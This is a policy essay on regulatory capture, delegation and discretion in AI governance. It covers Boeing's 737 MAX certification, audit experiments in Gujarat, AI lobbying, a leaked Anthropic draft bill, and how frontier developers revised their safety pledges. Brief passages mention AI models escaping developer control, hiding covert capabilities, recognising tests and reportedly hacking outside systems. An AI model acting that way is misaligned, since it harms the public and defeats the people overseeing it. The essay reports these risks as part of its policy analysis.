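In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of capture, the economist George Stigler argued that industries seek out regulation and that it usually operates for their benefit. A rule that raises prices may earn each of ten companies millions while costing each customer a few dollars, so only the companies organise. Stigler expected established companies to favour rules that keep competitors out. In AI, such a rule might require a licence that only large developers can afford, which would exclude start-ups.

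*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) models how a company can capture the agency that regulates it. Congress sets the company's terms without knowing its true costs. The agency sometimes discovers that these costs are low. If it keeps quiet, the company can continue to charge as if they were high, so the company has a reason to reward its silence. Congress can respond by paying the agency to report low costs. It can also reduce what the company gains from the agency's silence, even if this makes regulation less efficient.

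Suppose an official can exempt a developer from tests that cost $100 million if she finds its model harmless. She discovers that the model is dangerous, but the exemption would still save the developer $100 million. Favours such as a future job are an inefficient way to pay someone, so suppose she values them at a tenth of what they cost. The developer could still offer her favours worth $10 million to her. If the law let her waive only tests that cost $5 million, the developer could offer her at most $500,000 in value, and the risk of disgrace might outweigh that. But developers of harmless models would then have to run almost all the tests.

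This argument supports limiting discretion more than abolishing it. In the delegation model, capture would give the regulator a bias towards leniency. Even when that bias is 0.7, the legislature does better with a well-placed minimum standard (an average loss of 0.26) than with a fixed rule (0.33). Laffont and Tirole also assume that Congress is trying to serve the public. If the industry has captured Congress too, tighter limits on the agency may protect whatever the industry got Congress to write.

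### What would prove capture

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue that anyone who calls a regulator captured should first explain what the public interest required, then show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted. The accuser should also show that the industry intended this shift and acted to bring it about. People often call a regulator captured only because they dislike a decision that pleased a company. A regulator that failed the public because it was mistaken or short of staff would not be captured by this standard.

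They also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, which reduces the benefits of regulation without eliminating them. Abolishing the regulator makes sense only when capture is strong. They point out that industries often use their influence to weaken rules, whereas Stigler concentrated on rules that protect companies from competitors.

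The first requirement is especially hard to meet in AI policy. When Wei and colleagues asked experts what regulation of general-purpose AI should achieve, they named 14 goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews and legal certainty in only one.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether aircraft are safe to fly in the US, and for decades it has let manufacturers' employees do part of its work. At Boeing, selected engineers could approve designs on the agency's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries. This saved the FAA from having to hire thousands of specialists.

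Boeing equipped its new 737 MAX with software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down automatically based on the reading of a single sensor. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings triggered MCAS repeatedly, and two planes crashed, killing 346 people.

In September 2020, the House transportation committee blamed Boeing's engineering assumptions and secrecy, along with "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". It found that FAA managers had overruled their specialists after Boeing objected to a safety demand about the MAX's rudder cables. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the responding employees who did work for the FAA said they perceived undue pressure.

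Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to fly the MAX without simulator training, and it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if regulators required that training. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about how MCAS worked while the agency was setting the training requirements.

By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the dispute over the rudder cables is better evidence of capture than MCAS is, although the cables did not cause the crashes. Officials who make a bad decision because a company lied to them haven't necessarily been captured by it. But the FAA had made itself easier to deceive by leaving so much of the detailed work to Boeing. An AI regulator with too few specialists might similarly rely on developers' staff to test their models.

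The Boeing 737 MAX case shows how badly delegation to a company can go, but a single case can't show how often that happens. Before the first MAX crash, US passenger airlines had gone more than nine years without a fatal crash while flying planes that the FAA had certified with manufacturers' help.

### Choosing which factories to inspect

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, tested a different kind of discretion with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The regulator's officials normally chose which factories to inspect, so they could leave alone owners who were friends or paid bribes. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers doubled the inspection rate and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random.

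The extra visits improved compliance only slightly and found fewer extreme polluters than the visits officials had chosen. Officials concentrated on the factories they expected to be dirtiest, which might receive ten inspections a year, while half of all factories received fewer than one.

The researchers then built a model of the regulator's choices and estimated its key parameters from the experiment. In their simulations, inspections that officials chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. The regulator achieved this with poor information about how much each factory polluted, so better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

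The threefold difference comes from a simulation, and the study did not look for bribery. Some officials may have protected particular owners even though discretion helped overall. Still, a rule that removed their discretion in order to prevent favouritism would have wasted most of the value of the inspections.

Officials in Gujarat could choose whom to inspect but could not set the pollution limits. An AI law could divide power in the same way, by fixing the safety requirements and letting the regulator decide which models and safeguards to examine most closely. The regulator could probably visit every frontier developer, since there are so few, but couldn't test every model for every danger. A developer would know what the law required but not what the regulator would examine, so it would have a reason to comply everywhere.

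### Influence over AI policy

Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 did not think industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about how much influence it had. They expected capture to lead to weak rules or no rules more than to the strict rules Stigler described. One interviewee pointed to companies' attempts to raise the compute thresholds in the EU AI Act.

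The interviewees most often mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies steer the debate towards some problems and away from others. It came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, compared with 13 for direct advocacy and 10 for influence over academics. None of the interviewees worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The sample is also too small to measure how much each route of influence matters, though it can identify them.

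Public comments on federal AI policy provide clearer evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information. At equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, and civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many. Only individuals cited fewer than businesses. If companies were overwhelming agencies with technical evidence, we would expect their comments to contain more of it than other people's. Trade associations, which often speak for companies, cited 1.7 times as many sources as companies and more than three times as many legal sources.

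Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little sign that companies capture agencies through public comments alone. However, the study counted what people cited, not what agencies did in response, and earlier research it reviews found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Well-connected companies may not need to rely on citations, since they can also make their case in private meetings, through the press or in testimony to Congress.

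Spending on lobbying and elections has grown quickly. Wei and colleagues cite a 120% rise in the number of US lobbyists working on AI issues in 2023, with industry hiring 85% of them. In August 2025 a political group called Leading the Future announced it had more than $100 million to spend on elections. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

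This spending shows an intent to influence policy, but not that it changed anyone's policy. AI companies have also spent on opposing sides, so the industry has no single position. The industry also split in California over SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed and large business and technology groups opposed, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. The bill became law despite that opposition.

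### Legislatures are open to capture too

Nearly all the election money is spent on electing legislators, who would also write any fixed rule. Taking power away from agencies therefore protects the public only if legislatures are harder to capture.

Stigler's own evidence suggests they may not be. He studied American states' weight limits on trucks in the early 1930s, when railways wanted to hold back a new competitor. States where farmers relied heavily on trucks tended to allow heavier loads. Legislatures had written these limits into law, and Stigler explained them by the strength of the interests on each side.

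Congress also contributed to the delegation at Boeing. In October 2018, about three weeks before the first 737 MAX crash, President Trump signed a law that directed the FAA to make fuller use of its power to delegate. Aircraft manufacturers, including Boeing, had lobbied for it. The law pushed an already compliant regulator further in that direction, whereas a stricter statute might have protected the public. Congress tightened the rules on delegation only in December 2020, after both crashes.

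Agencies often have to work more openly than legislators do. Tran and colleagues could study thousands of comments because agencies publish them. But according to Semafor, when Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were preparing an AI safety bill in 2026, AI companies and advocacy groups commented on a text the public had not seen. A headline on the financial news service Newsquawk (2026) then cited anonymous sources who said disagreements with Anthropic had put the senators' agreement on hold. Legislators don't have to publish such comments, answer them or persuade a court that they took the evidence seriously.

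Voters are more likely to notice a change to a statute than one of an agency's many technical decisions. Companies may therefore find it easier to influence agencies on technical details and legislatures on the outline of a law, especially if they can fund campaigns. Capture is also harder to undo when Congress has written it into a permanent statute than when it affects an agency's decisions. Nobody has measured which institution has given AI companies more of what they wanted.

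### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would have left officials with very little discretion. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could have blocked a model only if:

- the risk was foreseeable and imminent;
- it involved more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people; and
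- it came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

The Commerce Department would have had to prove this to a federal court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, notes that the court would have decided every question "without deference" to the department. The court would also have had to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

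The department could never have set standards for what counts as a safe model, and the bill would have displaced several state laws on frontier AI. Only Congress could then have made the rules stricter. The law would have been predictable for developers, but nobody could have updated it quickly as new dangers appeared.

Anthropic had seemed to want more from government in June, when its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for legal authority to "block or deter dangerous deployments". Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of using strict rules to lock in its dominance, as in Stigler's theory. But the framework that Anthropic (2026) published would have covered only companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending a year, so it would have been a poor way to keep out start-ups.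 In October critics instead accused Anthropic of writing rules too weak to stop it.

Anthropic had a reason other than profit to distrust discretion. Between the two proposals, the Commerce Department had used a private letter to force it to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) also lists a court ruling that struck down the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company. Hashim himself attributes the draft to a company that "a capricious executive branch" had targeted. Officials who punish a company for political reasons serve neither industry nor the public, and requiring them to go to court would help protect against them.

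The draft is good evidence that a developer tried to shape the law in its own interest, but not of capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because Congress had not adopted it. The leak also gave opponents a chance to respond. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that within days Anthropic said the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, while a spokesperson described its contents as "sensible policies". Hashim, otherwise a harsh critic, thought the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some respects, including company security and models that escape control.

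### Who should choose and pay the verifier

Anthropic's draft would have relied on independent evaluators to check developers' models. Evaluators could have certified themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require a licence. Developers could have paid the evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI objected that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits.

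Factories in Gujarat chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was usually higher.

The researchers randomly moved 233 of 473 factories to a new system and left the rest in the old one. As 3ie, an organisation that evaluates development programmes, describes it, the new system had four parts:

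- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent agencies rechecked a random sample of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned a bonus for accuracy.

Duflo and colleagues found that auditors in the new system gave falsely favourable results 80% less often than those in the old one, and that the factories then reduced their pollution. Because the researchers introduced most of the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Gujarat's regulator started changing its rules in response to the results, according to 3ie.

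A ban on fees that depend on the result would not solve this problem for AI, because a disappointed developer could still hire another verifier next year. Suppose a verifier expects $3 million in future profit from a developer and has a 50% chance of losing the contract if it writes a critical report. Writing that report then costs it $1.5 million on average. If a regulator rechecks one report in twenty and catches every false report it rechecks, the penalty for a false report has to exceed $30 million to outweigh that loss. If the regulator rechecks one in five, the penalty has to exceed $7.5 million. If the regulator assigns the verifier and pays it from a common fund, the developer can't take its business elsewhere, and a much smaller penalty is enough.

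*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites the risk of capture as an argument against a central government regulator for AI. It adds that professions whose work AI threatens, such as lawyers, might also try to influence the regulator in their favor. But the Gujarat results suggest that private overseers can depend on industry even more than officials do if the companies they oversee choose and pay them.

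The audit system would be harder to use for AI. An inspector can remeasure the pollution from a chimney, but two honest experts may disagree about whether a model's safeguards are adequate. There may also be too few qualified verifiers to assign them at random, and developers would worry about giving strangers access to their most valuable secrets. A regulator could still recheck the parts that have clear answers, such as whether a verifier ran the tests it reported and got the same scores. The regulator would also have to decide who was qualified for the pool, and developers would have a strong interest in that decision.

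## Company safety pledges and how they were revised

An outside verifier needs a standard to check a developer against, and so far that has mostly been the developer's own frontier safety framework, which the company can rewrite at any time. Several companies have rewritten theirs since 2023 and published each version, so outsiders can see how long a promise lasted when only the company that made it could enforce it.

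### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

The policy relied on triggers, like the adaptive laws that Skladany proposes. Anthropic would test its models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Once a model reached a certain level of capability, the company would need a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 applied to models at the time, and ASL-3 required stronger protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic (2026) later said it had described these two in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more.

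Anthropic wrote that if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time, the scheme committed it to stop scaling up its models, or to hold back new ones, until it could comply. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened with the same promise, calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

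The first version also had an escape clause that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". This could apply, for example, if a clearly bad actor was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and more AI would help to prevent it. Anthropic also reserved the right to revise the policy, and this turned out to matter more than the escape clause.

### The revisions of 2024 and 2025

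When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it admitted several lapses. It finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, and leaving these out can make a model look less capable than it is. In one area, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the safety margin that the policy required. It considered the risk from these lapses minimal, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and a better way of tracking whether it followed them.

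Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in October 2024, lengthened the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six and dropped the fixed safety margin. Anthropic argued that the shorter interval had made its teams rush, and that the science of testing was too immature to support a precise margin. Supporters of adjustable rules expect experience to lead to corrections like these. But Anthropic was also relaxing rules it had just broken, and it could do so without the agreement of anyone outside the company.

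The same version widened the escape clause, which no longer required a malicious actor or an emergency. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then add little to a danger that already existed. Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. These conditions attached a burden to using the clause, as Lohmann recommends, but Anthropic would have judged for itself whether it had met them.

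Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy, in March 2025, dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level by the time the company built models at the level below. Anthropic decided that this commitment added needless complexity, because dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat groups. Yet it had been part of the case for taking the pause seriously. When a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would stop, Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the company, had pointed to its commitment to set the conditions for halting after ASL-3 by the time it reached ASL-3.

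Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025 and dropped the ASL-3 requirement to protect models against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards that month. Time inconsistency predicts this pattern, in which a standard is loosened just as it falls due. Anthropic's argument for the change was that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) was more likely to lead to this than theft by one of the few employees capable of it. Outsiders had no good way to tell whether this argument or the pressure of having to meet the standard mattered more.

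The pledge did lead to spending on safety. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic developed classifiers, programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. The company says the policy made it do this, and that some competitors then adopted similar classifiers. This is Anthropic's own account, and it might have built some of these safeguards anyway, but the pledge would probably not have had this effect if nobody inside the company had believed it.

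### Version 3.0 drops the pause

Early in 2026, Anthropic was approaching another threshold, for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to publish a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than the company would like. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway.

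Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which no longer contains the threshold for entry-level research or the language that implied a pause. The remaining threshold for automated research is much higher. A model would reach it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own plans include keeping its ASL-3 protections and recording all critical AI development inside the company. The industry recommendations are more demanding. At the higher thresholds, for example, a developer should be able to make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not steal its models and cause a catastrophe with them. Anthropic writes that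 it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to meeting these recommendations.

In place of the pause, Anthropic promised two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that are "not hard commitments", against which the company grades itself in public. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, sets out how dangerous Anthropic thinks its models are and why it believes the benefits justify going ahead. It also promised to delay development in certain situations, which depend on its competitors and on whether a model is "highly capable", meaning that it has reached the higher threshold for automated research:

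| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good |
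| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |
| Anything else | No promise to delay, though Anthropic may choose to |

A close race with at least one careless rival falls in the last row. A promise to stop would be most useful to the public in such a race.

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's old policy was also conditional, because it had an escape clause. Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors had weaker ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will add stronger ones if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. As with expiry dates for laws, the default matters most when nothing triggers a change. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. When it doesn't know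 what its rivals are doing, the new policy leaves it free to go ahead, whereas the old one kept the strong safeguards in place.

### How the new policy has worked so far

Anthropic revised version 3.0 four times in its first five months. Some changes strengthened outside checks. In April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees that helps choose the company's board, gained the power to demand an external review of a Risk Report, and it must now approve the reviewers. Another change restricted information. Anthropic first promised to share the full reports with all staff who had ordinary security clearance, but since July the requirement has covered only 200 employees.

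Both promises to delay depend on the definition of a "highly capable" model, which changed twice. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant a doubling in the pace of AI progress, not in researchers' productivity. If the industry's effective computing power normally grew ninefold in a year, a doubling would mean 81-fold growth. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) then added that the threshold is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it enough to keep the overall pace steady. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Competitors can hardly predict when a promise will take effect if Anthropic is still working out what triggers it.

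A company's safety pledge may change without warning. Anthropic's board approves changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect. The FRONTIER Act, by comparison, would give developers 180 days' notice of a new compute threshold. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy was still in force when the company last updated the policy's web page, on 2 December 2026.

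Anthropic has met several of its Roadmap goals. One was to build an internal system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders the company pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it did so on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The goal wasn't trivial, since Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. But Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

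The Risk Reports give outsiders more to dispute than a simple assurance would. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its assessment of misaligned models on eight numbered claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also lists ways the assessment could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. But a report that found the risk unacceptable would not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop. The policy requires an outside review only if the trust asks for one, or if a model is highly capable and the public version of the report leaves out important information.

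### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was that its competitors had not made similar commitments. It argued that if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. In 2023 it had hoped that governments would step in by the time its requirements became too hard for one company to meet, but it wrote that federal action had been slow and that politics had turned towards competitiveness. Some safeguards might also be impossible for any company to achieve alone. The think tank RAND had concluded that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

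An invented example shows the limits of the argument about competitors. Suppose a careful developer and a careless one are equally advanced. The chance of a catastrophe is 1% if both pause to install strong safeguards, 4% if the careful developer continues without them, and 10% if it pauses alone and the careless one takes the lead. If q is the chance that the careless developer also pauses when the careful one does, the risk from pausing is 10 − 9q per cent. This is lower than the 4% risk from continuing only if q is above two thirds.

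A promise to pause only if the other developer also pauses would avoid this gamble, as long as each could check on the other. The argument therefore supports conditional promises better than it supports having no promise. It also depends on the 4% figure, which is the careful developer's own estimate of the risk if it leads, and every developer has a reason to believe that it is the careful one. If that risk were really 9%, pausing would be safer whenever q was above one in nine.

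Anthropic found its thresholds much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't prove that the risk was high. It supported a longer laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

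This ambiguity was dangerous in combination with the pause. Williams and Freund explain that declaring a threshold crossed could have led to very expensive safeguards or a halt, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. Anthropic says that in biology it took the cautious course and added the safeguards despite unclear evidence, at a reasonable cost. The incentive would have been stronger at higher levels, where safeguards would cost more or might not exist.

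### Trust and honesty

Critics of the rewrite mostly accepted that the old policy could not work. In his blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that essentially nobody wanted Anthropic to pause merely because it had said it would. He credited the company for announcing the change before it had to break the promise in practice. But he thought it had still broken promises that people had relied on and had made future agreements harder, both between developers and with governments.

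People disagree about how firm the promise had been. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. Hubinger maintained that he had meant only that the policy was clear about where the lines were, and had not claimed they would never move. Mowshowitz found this unconvincing because Hubinger had so sharply dismissed people who doubted the pause.

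Whether Anthropic's pledge was binding matters because people acted on the belief that it was. According to Habryka, that belief gave people a "social license" to work there and led critics to leave the company alone. Someone who took a job on that basis is in a similar position to the developer who builds a testing facility to a published specification. The company benefited from the promise in 2023, and by 2026 the people who had relied on it had already made their decisions. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic now had "no commitments, only statements of intent".

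Anthropic seems to have faced little penalty for the breach. Newspapers covered it, and some safety advocates lost faith in the company. But seven months later, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Investors may not have cared about the pledge, or may have welcomed its end. People who did care could refuse to work for Anthropic or to believe its later pledges, but they had no power to fine it.

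Williams and Freund also disliked the update at first, mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted governments to act, whereas a worrying paragraph in a Risk Report won't. They came to see the update more favourably after comparing the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and either fallen behind or used the escape clause, which would have tempted the company to understate how much risk it was adding. They preferred an open change with more transparency to either option.

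Their approval is conditional. They worry that other companies will treat the update as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without publishing anything like a Risk Report in return. They also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing any model above a certain capability. Neither promise would depend on rivals or on the uncertain science of testing. Outsiders could check the staffing promise fairly easily if Anthropic published the numbers.

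### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI made its safety policy depend on competitors' actions before Anthropic did. It published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. In the second version, published in April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm rigorously that this had happened, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

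If two companies both had this clause, the last condition would stop either from using it to drop its safeguards below the other's, so they couldn't push each other down step by step. But the clause ties OpenAI's minimum to the least careful developer with a dangerous model. If that developer had almost no safeguards, the condition would require very little. OpenAI would also have to know what its rival's safeguards were, which is hard when many of them are secret.

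Google made its Frontier Safety Framework conditional in February 2025, a year before Anthropic's rewrite. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, had first published the framework in May 2024. The revised version described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and Google's adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. This made Google's response to some risks less certain. In September 2025, Google expanded the list of risks to include models that could manipulate people on a large scale.

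On the same day in February 2025, Google dropped a much simpler pledge. In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, it had published a list of AI uses it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. The new version of its principles replaced this list with a promise of human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law. Explaining the change, two senior executives said that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead in AI development.

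Google's weapons pledge lasted more than six years. It was easy to understand and had no thresholds or escape clause, which made it the kind of simple rule that Kydland and Prescott favoured. People noticed at once when Google dropped it, but Google only had to publish a web page to do so.

### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven AI developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, jointly made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. They promised, among other things, to have experts attack their models before release to find weaknesses, to protect the models from theft, and to develop ways to label AI-generated content. Nine more companies signed later. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

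*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

The study could count only what companies had made public, and companies have good reasons to keep some defences secret, so a score of zero doesn't prove that a company had poor security. But two years after the promise, outsiders couldn't tell whether most of the companies had kept it, which made the commitment weak regardless of what the companies were doing in private. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet each promise, in a form that others can verify.

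The chemical industry has a longer record of this kind of promise. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American chemical manufacturers' association created a programme called Responsible Care. From 1989 the association required its members to sign up to environmental and safety principles. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions figures that American factories must report to the government. It found no evidence that joining made companies improve faster, and members improved more slowly than non-members.

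King and Lenox's explanation is that a programme without penalties attracts companies that want its reputation more than its discipline. Dirtier companies were more likely to join, and the association had not expelled anyone for failing to comply. Because the study compared members with non-members, it would have missed any improvement that Responsible Care produced across the whole industry. Still, chemical companies had to report their emissions, so researchers could eventually check whether members had kept their promise. AI developers have no equivalent figure to report for the danger of their models.

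The newest joint promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

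- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, including whether they break into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too;
- an independent committee of the board that hears from all of these and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. His adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that they were accepting responsibility, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", as Basu reported.

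The accord improves on the 2023 commitments by including outside auditors. But the auditors report to the company's own board, so the public may learn little more than before. That could matter because an internal team can find a problem and still fail to get anyone to act on it. The New York Times reported the same day that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee might do better, but only if its members are prepared to overrule the executives, and outsiders might not know if they weren't.

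### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

Two months after the accord, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models for six weeks, though no agreement required it to. Amodei announced the pause on 30 November and said it was meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause did not necessarily stop Anthropic from training new models or using them internally.

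In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral, and hopes to "formalize" them over time. He presents them as demonstrating the principles he wants in legislation, including speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. He still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but thinks developers now need to slow down.

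The delay is some evidence against the most pessimistic view of the February rewrite, that a company which drops its promise to pause will never pause. Mowshowitz wrote in April that he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and significantly hurt its own interests by doing so. It is unclear whether six weeks qualifies. He also said he had more hope of a company taking a stand on a particular occasion than of one promising to take a stand later, and the delay fits that prediction well.

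Restraint of this kind avoids some of the problems of the old policy. Anthropic didn't have to prove or deny that a model had crossed an ambiguous threshold, and it could weigh the evidence from November 2026 instead of following rules it had written in 2023. But a competitor deciding in October whether to delay its own model could not have counted on Anthropic to do the same, and in December it still couldn't know what Anthropic would do about the model after that. An advance promise might have persuaded the competitor to wait, while a delay announced after the fact gives the competitor six weeks to catch up, unless Anthropic's example leads it to delay too.

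Amodei argues that when Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, other companies follow because they compete for the same employees and customers. This happened to some extent with the Responsible Scaling Policy, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar frameworks within months. But publishing a framework costs much less than giving up six weeks of sales, so this is weak evidence that rivals will copy a delay.

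### Why the pledges gave way

Every one of these companies could revise its own pledge without anyone's permission, so the ease of revision doesn't explain why they kept some promises and dropped others. Anthropic built its ASL-3 safeguards, though it could have abandoned them as easily as it abandoned the pause. The difference seems to be how burdensome the promises were to keep. Anthropic found the ASL-3 safeguards manageable, whereas the safeguards at higher levels might have been impossible, which would have left it halted indefinitely. Promises that a company can revise may therefore work reasonably well until they become very burdensome to keep, and then give little protection.

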